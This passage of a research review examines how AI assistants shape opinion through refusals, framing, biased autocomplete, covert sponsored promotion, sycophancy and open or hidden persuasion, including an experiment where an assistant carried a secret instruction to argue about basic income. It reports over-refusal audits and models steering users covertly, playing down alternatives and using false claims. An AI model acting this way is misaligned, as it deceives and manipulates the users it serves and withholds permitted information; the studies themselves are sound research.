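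Open refusals have since become rarer, at least at OpenAI. In February 2025 the company announced a shift towards "intellectual freedom." Later that year Dai and colleagues began giving models the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues every two weeks and asking them to repeat it. Since the text was in the request, a model could not fail for lack of knowledge. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time, most often for pages about American politicians, Joe Biden above all. GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the time.

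Those figures overstate the improvement because Dai and colleagues counted only open refusals, and GPT-5 often offered a "neutral" summary or a version with passages removed. These responses may be more useful to someone who wants an overview, but they make it harder to see what the model has withheld.

The same audit detected changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not increase. In early September, GPT-5 went from refusing no pages on abortion to refusing 20%, during the week when Texas legislators passed a bill against abortion pills. GPT-4.1's refusal rate on abortion rose to 30% soon afterwards. Dai and colleagues then gave GPT-4.1 the "Abortion" page another 100 times. It openly refused 88 times and failed to comply in some other way the other 12 times.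 It never refused a control page about skilled workers. The rise on abortion was therefore probably real, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it was related to the Texas bill.

### Does refusing limit a provider's influence?

If a voter asks an assistant, "Should I vote for the school bond?", the assistant could recommend a vote. It could also decline to recommend one but explain the cost, the repairs and the arguments on each side, or decline to discuss the bond at all.

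The case for refusing is strongest when the alternative is recommending how to vote. Suppose 100 of the people who ask about a bond measure would follow any recommendation, and that without one, 60 would vote yes and 40 no. If the assistant tells them all to vote no, the bond's 20-vote lead among them becomes a 100-vote deficit, a swing of 120. If it refuses to discuss the bond and all 100 leave that line blank, the bond loses only its 20-vote lead. Refusing also gives the provider much less control over which side benefits, because that depends on how those voters were already leaning.

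An assistant that refuses to discuss a bond measure withholds information from voters, and keeping an issue off the agenda can itself be a form of power. A partial refusal may change the result more than a complete one. If the assistant explains the repairs the bond would fund but leaves out a cheaper plan because it "can't verify" the details, the voter gets a one-sided answer that looks complete.

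Declining to recommend a vote limits a provider's influence if the assistant still supplies the relevant facts and treats both sides alike. Declining to give the facts is more like steering users, especially if the assistant does it on only one side of a dispute.

How much a refusal matters also depends on what people do next, and none of these audits tracked that. Dai and colleagues cite user studies which found that people prefer refusals with explanations and alternatives to bare ones, but this preference doesn't show whether they rephrase the question, look elsewhere or give up. Mia Taylor and Chris Johnson, the voters who got past an assistant's first reply in 2026, may not be typical, because people who gave up would have had less to tell a reporter.

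### Removing refusals from open-weight models

Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with the skill and computers can change them or alter how the model runs. *Refusal Steering* (2025) altered a Qwen3 model from the Chinese company Alibaba using a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts the model's internal activity as it writes. The original model refused to say what young Chinese people think of their political system. The altered one gave a balanced answer without switching to anti-Chinese propaganda, so the original had refused despite already having the knowledge to answer.

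This method can't restore facts that were never in the training data, and it does little for people who use the provider's own app, where they can't alter the model. A model advertised as free of refusals may still have some. In Pan and Xu's study, a version of Llama 2 called "uncensored" had a refusal rate of 2.8%, the highest of any American model they tested, although their keyword search would also have counted short answers such as "I do not know" as refusals.

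Open weights let developers remove a model's refusals, but they can also spread those refusals, because a company may build on the model without noticing them. Pan and Xu mention such concerns about GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists based on Alibaba's Qwen.

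## Experiments on framing and choice: influence without open argument

To test whether a slanted answer changes anyone's mind, researchers can give people different versions at random and compare what they then think or choose. The experiments closest to agenda setting use an assistant that doesn't openly argue for a position. It summarises some history, finishes a sentence or suggests a book, which most people take as ordinary help.

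Researchers often report changes of opinion in standard deviations, which express the change relative to how much people's opinions normally differ. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations moves someone from the middle of the population to a position beyond 58% of it.

### Framing true facts

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about two events. One was the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work, and the other was a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some participants read summaries from Wikipedia and the rest read ones by GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models.

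GPT-4o wrote three versions, all factually accurate. For the default version, the researchers told it to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they gave it political opinions taken from survey data. Participants then answered questions about related present-day issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

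Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47, compared with 3.57 for readers of the default AI summaries, 3.67 for the liberal ones and 3.36 for the conservative ones. These differences from Wikipedia are small, at 0.14, 0.28 and 0.13 standard deviations respectively. A change of 0.1 points is equivalent to one reader in ten moving one step along the scale.

The default summaries are the most relevant to the argument about providers, because nobody had asked for a tilt, but their effect is also the least certain result. When Shu and colleagues analyzed liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately, the default summaries had no significant effect on any group, and a further analysis moderately supported the conclusion that there was none. Wikipedia also isn't a perfectly neutral baseline. The lean in the text is better established than its effect on readers, because GPT-4o also framed a wide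 range of similar events in a liberal way, even with simpler instructions.

The liberal summaries moved readers of all political views by about the same amount, while the conservative ones had a clear effect only on conservatives. The researchers suggest this may be because the conservative instructions conflicted with the model's own lean. If so, a provider could more easily push people in the direction its model already leans. The experiment did not measure whether readers noticed any slant.

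Framing can also affect which values people bring to a decision. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first spent up to ten minutes talking to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been instructed not to recommend anything or advocate any value. The others read a fixed list of considerations generated by the same three models. Everyone then filled in a standard questionnaire about their values.

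People who talked to an assistant gave more weight to their own interests, relative to their obligations to others, than people who read the list. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the assistant, and all three assistants moved people in nearly the same direction. This is close to what Weaver, McCombs and Shaw mean by the salience of attributes, since the assistants seem to have changed which considerations felt important without favouring an answer. People's ratings of the assistant did not predict how far their values shifted.

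However, the effect had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI. People's advice kept words and ideas from their own conversations but did not become detectably more alike.

In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger kind of framing. In 2024 they had 336 participants rate their preferred level of US defence spending from 1 to 8, exchange at least six messages with a chatbot, and rate it again. One chatbot favoured cuts, another favoured increases and a third stayed neutral. The paper presents this as a test of framing alone, because all three chatbots gave accurate information. But the two biased chatbots had instructions to "persuasively convince the user", so the experiment borders on open persuasion.

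Ratings rose by an average of 0.18 points after a conversation with the pro-increase chatbot, and fell by 0.25 with the neutral one and 0.44 with the pro-cuts one. Only the pro-increase chatbot's effect differed significantly from the neutral one's, by about 0.4 standard deviations. The comparison leaves out 178 recruits who dropped out or did not complete the required steps. If people who disliked a biased chatbot were more likely to give up, the results would overstate how persuasive it was.

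Wise and colleagues also report a backfire effect, in which a chatbot pushes people further from its own position. They say that a third of conservatives resisted the pro-cuts chatbot and over half of liberals resisted the pro-increase one. This apparent resistance to manipulation looks doubtful given the results from the neutral group. After talking to the pro-cuts chatbot, 34% of conservatives wanted more defence spending than before, compared with 26% of conservatives who talked to the neutral chatbot. With 35 people in each group, that is a difference of three people.

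The evidence for backfire among liberals is weaker still. The researchers put 32 of the 62 liberals who used the pro-increase chatbot in this category, but most of those 32 did not change their rating. Only 7 of the 62 (11%) lowered it, compared with 13% of liberals who used the neutral chatbot, and 37% raised it, compared with 13% in the neutral group.

The study did not systematically measure whether people noticed the bias, though some objected to what the chatbots told them. One liberal told the pro-increase chatbot in capital letters that it was wrong, and a conservative swore repeatedly at the pro-cuts one.

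### Suggesting the user's own words

Autocomplete gives a provider a different way to influence opinion, because users may adopt the suggested words as their own. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. People whose writing assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side as people who wrote without AI. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

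Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, Jakesch and others followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, published in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone. Another saw suggestions from GPT-3.5, about 24 words long and always in favour of testing, which they could accept with the tab key. A third group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing.

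People who saw suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. The list of arguments had a smaller effect, so the arguments alone can't explain all of the change.

About 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of the suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. This finding is less certain than the main one because these people were not randomly assigned to ignore the suggestions and may have differed from the others from the start.

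In the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before the writing task. The participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with suggestions from GPT-4 that leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. Their opinions moved from their earlier positions towards the suggestions, while the control group's did not.

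These suggestions did contain arguments, but they looked like the participants' own. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant writing about the death penalty typed "In my view", and the AI offered to finish the sentence by saying that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. About three quarters of participants called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the tool had influenced them.

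The researchers warned some participants beforehand that the tool was biased and told others right afterwards, but both groups shifted as much as people who were told nothing. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, the senior author, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would work better if it appeared next to each biased suggestion.

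It is still unclear why people's opinions changed. They may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had written, or read their essay and concluded that this must be what they thought. Or the suggested arguments may have been the first to come to mind when they answered the survey. The first two explanations apply only when people write, while the third could apply to anything an assistant puts on the screen. The shift among people who accepted no suggestions fits the third explanation a little better, though they may have written similar things in their own words.

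Naaman told Science News that changing the votes of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could flip an election. But the experiments didn't measure votes, and the researchers had deliberately made the suggestions one-sided. An ordinary writing tool with a slight bias would presumably have a smaller effect.

### Steering a purchase

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied choices instead of opinions. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles, expecting to receive it afterwards. Some used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or one of three models from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

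The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better than the others on average, and someone choosing at random would have picked one 20% of the time.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
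| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The accuracy figure is the share of books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. Participants who noticed no promotion count as zero.

The experiment in the second row directly tested a default within an answer. The chatbot put the sponsored book first in a swipeable list of suggestions and described every book neutrally. People chose the sponsored book somewhat more often than expected by chance, but not significantly more often than people using the search page did. So being first gave the sponsored books little advantage.

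However, first place in a list is a weak default, because the participants still had to choose a book. Ranking would probably matter more if an assistant recommended only its top choice, or bought that book itself unless the user objected. Users also can't choose a book from the list if the assistant leaves it out.

The wording of the descriptions made a much bigger difference. When the researchers told the models to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% of participants chose one. The models praised these books lavishly, tied them to the reader's tastes and wrote 67 more words about them on average. They described the other books flatly or with caveats.

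Playing down the alternatives was more closely linked to success than praising the sponsored book. Readers chose sponsored books more often when the model hedged about the other books or described them briefly. This is a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics. They also praised sponsored books so consistently that the researchers could hardly test the effect of praise. Still, the result fits the worry about omission. Readers may be sceptical when told that a book is brilliant, but they will probably just pass over one described as "fine, though slow in places".

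Only 22% of the people who talked to the promoting chatbot reported any bias. Those who did were usually right about which books it was promoting. The warning and labels helped more people identify the promoted books, but the fall in sponsored choices, from 61.2% to 55.5%, was not statistically significant. Readers could see from the label that a book was sponsored, but not that the chatbot was also talking down the others.

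Hiding the promotion made it less effective. Compared with only putting sponsored books first, open promotion raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34 percentage points, and covert promotion raised it by 14. A provider that hid its promotion to avoid being noticed would therefore have given up about 60% of the gain.

Participants could swap their book for one dollar, and between 30% and 39% of each group kept it, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots created genuine conviction. But the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, so if about two thirds of participants preferred a dollar, most of them can't have cared much which book they got. That presumably made them easier to steer.

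The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. In the three groups whose chatbots had promoted books, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it, while the share barely changed among people who had used the search page. Some people clearly minded being steered by a chatbot once they knew, but most who had kept their book still kept it.

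In *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, Tang and Shin (2026) describe their experiment, in which 179 people did everyday tasks with one of three chatbots. One was ordinary, one inserted undisclosed advertisements and one labelled its sponsored suggestions. For example, the second chatbot might mention a particular calorie-tracking app when asked for a diet and exercise plan. Half of the participants who received advertisements said they had not noticed any advertising language.

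The advertisements made the chatbot 3–4% worse at many tasks, but many participants preferred its answers and found them friendlier and more helpful. Many also said that the chatbot had influenced their decisions. These reports are weaker evidence than the book choices, because people often misjudge what influences them, as the autocomplete users did. The experiment shows what could happen without a promise like OpenAI's that advertisements will not influence ChatGPT's answers.

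An assistant can also narrow the choice before it recommends anything. In a column for Bocconi University, the economist Martino Banchio describes asking an assistant for a restaurant and being asked whether it should be meat or fish, elegant or informal, and at what budget. If the town has 40 restaurants and each answer rules out half of those remaining, five are left after three questions. If the assistant never asked about distance, it may already have ruled out a good restaurant around the corner, even though the user answered every question truthfully.

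Banchio argues that this power has limits, because the user makes the final decision and the assistant doesn't fully know what they like. He compares the assistant to a waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish, persuading some customers but not others. His research with colleagues at Stanford and Reddit suggests that an assistant does better if it varies its questions and recommendations at random. That would also make steering harder to detect, since an auditor who asked twice would get two different conversations. Banchio's argument is theoretical, and he gives no figures for how much the questions change people's choices.

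### Which issues people consider important

The experiments so far have measured opinions, values and choices. None measured which public issues people considered most important, as McCombs and Shaw did in 1968. The Dutch study of voice assistants did, but it was a survey of existing users, not an experiment.

The study compared 112 Google Assistant users, 126 Facebook users and 114 users of the news site NOS. Each day they listed the five most important issues facing the country and the five most important in the news. Coders sorted the 3,965 answers into topics and events, and the researchers checked whether each answer was among that day's five most common.

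*Hey Google, What is in the News?* found that Google Assistant users agreed with each other least, while Facebook users agreed about as much as NOS users. The researchers had predicted that NOS users would agree most and Facebook users least, with Google Assistant users in between. They also found little support for their expectation that trust in a channel and attention to its news would strengthen its influence on what people considered important.

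The result could mean that the assistant gave each person a different selection of news. But people who like getting their news from a smart speaker may already have had more varied interests, and they may also have used other sources. The researchers did not compare people's lists with what each channel had reported, so they could not tell these explanations apart.

Researchers could test whether an AI assistant's daily briefing affects which issues people consider most urgent. They could randomly assign people to briefings that lead with either schools or crime, then ask them what the government should deal with first.

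### Sycophancy as a counterforce

Sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with their users, could limit a provider's power to push everyone the same way. But the main worry about sycophancy has been that it drives people towards extremes. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this with 1,510 Americans in March 2026.

Each participant made ten decisions from a set of 30. One was how much of $3 to give a stranger, and another was how strongly to support a policy that raises incomes but causes inflation. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided immediately or talked to a chatbot for a few minutes before deciding. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and for some decisions the researchers told it to be more sycophantic than usual.

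Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving about five arguments for the user's initial leaning for every three against it. The researchers described the experiment to 249 experts in the social and computer sciences, and 82% predicted that the chatbot would drive people with opposite leanings further apart. Instead, it brought them closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. The extra-sycophantic version brought them together less, but it did not leave them significantly further apart than people who had no chat.

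This seems to have happened because a flattering answer can still be informative. People heard some arguments against their view and some facts they didn't know, and on questions with a correct answer they became slightly more accurate. They may also have discounted the flattery. Participants who used AI at least once a week converged more than the others, perhaps because they knew how agreeable chatbots are.

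Evidence from real users is useful because the audits of political pandering and the Financial Times analysis used simulated ones. But most of these decisions were economic puzzles, about which people have few loyalties. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a study by Rathje and others that tested attitudes on four highly polarised political issues and found no effect from standard models.

Convergence is good if the information is sound, but if a provider slanted it, the same process could draw both groups towards the slant, even if the assistant politely agreed with each of them. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) tested the effects of slant and tone separately in an experiment on ranked-choice voting, where voters rank the candidates instead of picking one. Participants saw information for or against the system, in a neutral or highly sycophantic tone. The slant had a strong effect on their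 attitudes, and the tone had a smaller one.

People who had already come across ranked-choice voting were less affected by both. Surprisingly, people who already trusted AI were also less affected by slanted information. Those who assumed that machines are objective were more affected.

Sycophancy may not increase much further, since users don't seem to want more of it. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. The researchers also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, those models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, with no upward trend over time. Sharma and colleagues, however, found that users gave more approval to conversations in which Claude took over too much, possibly because people like being told what to do more than being told they are right.

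### Why the book choices moved more than political opinions

The largest effect in these experiments was commercial, a rise from 26.8% to 61.2% in how often people picked a sponsored book. If people's inclination to pick one follows a bell curve, that rise equals about 0.9 standard deviations, roughly three times the effect of the liberal history summaries and more than six times that of the default summaries.

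Some of the gap comes from the experiments' designs. The chatbots in the bookshop had instructions to promote particular books, while the default history summaries were not written to promote a view. Salvi and colleagues also asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere, so nearly everything they learned about the books came from the chatbot. The choice was also easy to influence because most participants had little reason to prefer one unfamiliar novel to another, whereas most adults already have a view on strikes.

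Some political choices, such as votes for little-known judges, are more like choosing a book, because voters may have no party loyalty to guide them. The experiment on ranked-choice voting is consistent with this, since people new to the subject were easier to influence. Nobody in these experiments chose between real candidates in an obscure race, so the size of the effect there is a guess, but it would probably be closer to the effect in the bookshop experiment than to the effect of the history summaries.

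The experiments provide little evidence about how long these effects last. Shu and colleagues, Wise and colleagues and the autocomplete researchers all measured opinions in the same session as the AI's influence. The book buyers also had only one session. Rahman and colleagues checked a later task and found that the effect had almost gone. They cite a study by Teng and others in which five-minute chats changed people's moral judgments for two weeks, but those chatbots had instructions to change people's judgments.

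A short-lived effect can matter if people decide straight away. A shopper may buy within a minute of reading a recommendation, and a voter may fill in a postal ballot with the assistant open. Such an effect matters less for opinions people act on months later, unless the assistant keeps repeating the same slant.

Providers have since released newer models than the ones in these experiments. The liberal framing of history was found in GPT-4o, so it is weak evidence of what ChatGPT writes now. The findings about how people respond will probably hold up better. Biased autocomplete shifted opinions with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Conlon and Schwardmann's result did not depend on which of their two models people used, and Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models in their bookshop.

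## Experiments on persuasion: one open conversation against eight weeks of hidden steering

A provider that wanted to move opinion could tell its assistant to argue. When researchers have given many assistants this instruction, a single conversation has typically moved people about ten points on a scale from 0 to 100. But in most of these experiments, the researchers chose the subject and paid people to discuss it. In November 2026, a team from Columbia and Yale published a test in which people talked about whatever they liked while the assistant covertly worked in arguments about one policy. Eight weeks of this had about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation.

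### What one conversation can do

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports on 76,977 responses from UK adults, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. GPT-4.5 moved people 10.5 points further than they moved without a persuasive conversation, while a 200-word message by the same model moved them 6.9 points. With GPT-4o, roughly 40% of the effect remained a month later.

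Providers control the factors that most increased persuasion. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence moved people 2.3 points more than simply telling it to be persuasive. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict how persuasive a reply would be, then had the assistant draft at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that open-source models achieved without it, but only about 0.6 points for models from the leading companies. Post-training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting up to 27%. Personal information about the user added less than half a point, so an assistant's memory may add less to its persuasiveness than people fear.

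A provider can also make its assistant more persuasive by accident. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved people 8.6 points, and the March 2025 version moved them 11.8. The two were probably the same size, but OpenAI had changed the post-training, presumably for reasons other than persuasion. The researchers estimated that ten times as much computing power in the first stage of training would add only 1.6 points.

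Elections are a harder test of persuasion because voters have parties to guide them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes a 2025 *Nature* study by Lin and others in which people talked to an AI that supported a leading candidate during campaigns in the US, Canada and Poland. These conversations changed preferences more than traditional video advertisements do. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the *Nature* and *Science* papers, notes that when the AI promoted a candidate, it persuaded only people who had opposed that candidate at the start. The AI was more persuasive when it discussed policies rather than personality, and least persuasive in the highly polarised US.

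Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared AI with campaign advertisements more directly. Their 19,145 participants discussed one of two American issues with one of seven models, or served as a comparison group. The researchers measured the percentage of people who took the chatbot's side afterwards, rather than points on an agreement scale. Chatbots raised support for giving illegal immigrants cheaper college tuition by 20 percentage points, and a campaign advertisement raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, chatbots arguing against an increase shifted opinion by 13.6 points and an advertisement by about 6, though the advertisement figure came from an earlier study and was adjusted for the comparison. The advertisements lasted a minute at most, so part of the difference may be due to the conversations being longer.

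Claude models were the most persuasive in this comparison and Grok the least, but the gap between them was smaller than the gap between Grok and the advertisement. Instructing GPT-4.1 to rely on information, which worked best in the *Science* experiments, made it clearly less persuasive. In the first of the two experiments, every chatbot argued for whatever the researchers assigned it.

In June 2026 a related team released *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), which compared AI with human persuaders. The researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the issues. The debaters spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also hired canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers.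 Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's side (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

No individual debater, canvasser or tournament winner reliably beat the AI average. The AI models' main advantage seems to have been speed. A debater took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it did no better than the coached debaters.

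The AI also changed how much money people gave away. In the last experiment, participants could keep a £1 bonus or give some of it to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a canvasser. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research group Forethought, objects that fractions of a pound may be weak evidence about real donations.

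When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

### True claims and false ones

In the June 2026 experiments, persuaders that made more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive. The AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across the groups of people and models, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, so false claims seem to have helped too. Participants' sense that a partner had lied had almost no relation to how many of the partner's claims were wrong.

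In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and concluded that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The *Nature* study seems to point the other way, since King's College London's *weaponising ai* quotes Lin and others as seeing no substantial persuasive gain from attempts to mislead. The two results are compatible if people are persuaded by the number of claims. A model pushed to produce more claims probably runs out of accurate ones, and the false ones persuade people about as well as the true ones.

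In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models argued for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. Models allowed to lie could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Instructing them to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to try.

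Safeguards like these restrain a provider's customers more than the provider, because the provider can rewrite them. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that if both sides in an election use the same company's models, they have equal access to persuasive AI, but the company can still favor one side by deciding which positions its models will refuse to argue for.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

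People have to receive a message before they can accept it. The political scientist John Zaller described persuasion in terms of these two steps in 1992, and *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) applied them to AI. If a message reaches 10% of voters and changes the minds of 10% of those, it changes the minds of 1% of voters. An experiment that pays people to have the conversation ensures that nearly all of them receive the message, so it measures only how many accept it.

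For a campaign, getting people to talk to a chatbot is expensive. Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48–74 with a chatbot, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by ordinary campaigning. However, they thought that ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand. (The models in that study, from 2024 and early 2025, were only about as persuasive as advertisements.)

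Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, used the same distinction in September 2026 to argue for calm. He accepts that AI can persuade people but calls this the "easy" part. He argues that getting someone's attention is difficult and changing an established view is harder still, and that these difficulties will limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future.

Hundreds of millions of people open a provider's assistant every week without an advertisement to bring them there, which solves part of the problem of getting their attention. But they come for help with tasks like fixing a spreadsheet or planning dinner. To persuade them about politics, the assistant has to wait until they mention something relevant, or raise the subject itself and risk looking strange.

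### An assistant with a hidden purpose

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured both steps by building their own assistant. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The assistant could search the web, read files and hold spoken conversations, much like ChatGPT or Claude. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 unless the user chose Claude Sonnet 5. If participants already used another assistant, the researchers asked them to bring over a summary of their preferences so that the new one had something to start from.

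For four weeks, participants got used to the assistant while doing small paid tasks, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. In early August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. The stealth group (1,422 people) got an assistant with a hidden instruction to persuade them. The control group (1,106) kept the ordinary assistant. The remaining 632 also kept it, but at the end of the eight weeks they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued with them. Everyone earned $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations, on any subject.

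The researchers chose universal basic income (UBI), regular and unconditional payments to every person, because they expected opinions about it to be easy to move. American politicians seldom discuss it and the parties have not divided over it, so many people have no firm view. It also comes up naturally in conversations about jobs, money and automation. On the researchers' platform, about 1.8% of conversations concerned economic problems and another 4.5% concerned everyday money and work, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. Finally, an AI company might want to promote UBI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, chairs a non-profit that has studied guaranteed income as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

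The hidden instruction told the assistant to argue against the user's existing opinion of UBI, but at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only when the user was already discussing something related. For example, someone who asked how to budget after losing a job might get the usual advice, followed by a remark that a basic income would soften such shocks. If an answer's closing paragraph brought up UBI in a forced way, the software deleted that paragraph before the user saw it.

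### The results

At the end, participants answered three questions about UBI, and the researchers combined the answers into an index. The table compares eight weeks of hidden steering with the single open conversation. For the yes-or-no row, the researchers treated a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month as a ballot measure and counted neutral answers as votes against.

| Measure | Eight weeks of hidden steering | One open conversation |
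|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| The same change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change on the yes-or-no measure | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Increase in feeling that the assistant was trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| Increase in feeling that it was biased, in standard deviations | 0.12 | 1.28 |

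The estimate of 0.034 is barely distinguishable from zero. Its 95% confidence interval runs from almost exactly 0 to 0.069, and the interval for the yes-or-no measure runs from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points. But the experiment was large enough to rule out a big effect, since even 0.069 would be only about a fifth of the effect of one open conversation.

The effect didn't seem to build up over time either. Velez and colleagues asked one of the UBI questions every week, and the difference between the stealth group and the others stayed near zero throughout.

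The direction of the argument may have mattered. Opponents of UBI moved 0.057 standard deviations towards it, while supporters moved only 0.022 away from it. The assistant argued against UBI less often, and when it did, it tended to acknowledge the policy's benefits first. This resembles the result of Shu and colleagues' experiment on historical summaries, in which conservative framing worked less well, perhaps because it conflicted with the model's own lean. The open conversation changed supporters' opinions more than opponents', so supporters were not simply harder to persuade.

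### Rarity explains only part of the gap

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to come across UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story to the daily digest on the home screen and, a week later, suggested conversations about economic topics. Both appeared for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had held at least one conversation in which the assistant mentioned UBI. The topic came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

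To work out how much this rarity matters, the researchers needed to know how many people the argument had reached. Some mentions of UBI did not argue the assigned side, so they used a stricter count than the 60%. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who had heard the assistant argue its side by 51 percentage points. The average effect over the whole group equals the share reached multiplied by the effect on those people, so

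effect on those reached = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

This assumes that the hidden instruction had no effect on people who never heard the argument, which seems reasonable.

Rarity explains only part of the difference. If the people reached had moved about as far as those who had the open conversation, the stealth group's average would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18. It was 0.034. Failing to reach people therefore cut the effect roughly in half, and the message's weaker effect on those it did reach cut it by a further factor of about five.

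Hidden steering probably had a weak effect partly because the chatbot said little about UBI. A typical stealth conversation that mentioned UBI included 54 words about it, while the open chatbot wrote 212. If persuasion depends on the number of claims, as the June 2026 experiments suggest, a passing remark would persuade less because it makes fewer of them.

Timing also matters, because the open conversation took place in the middle of the final survey and people answered the questions straight afterwards, while many in the stealth group had last read a remark about UBI weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening to mention UBI in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 standard deviations, about twice the estimate for all participants. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data, and people who discuss money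 the day before a survey may be unusual, but the result fits other studies in which effects faded quickly.

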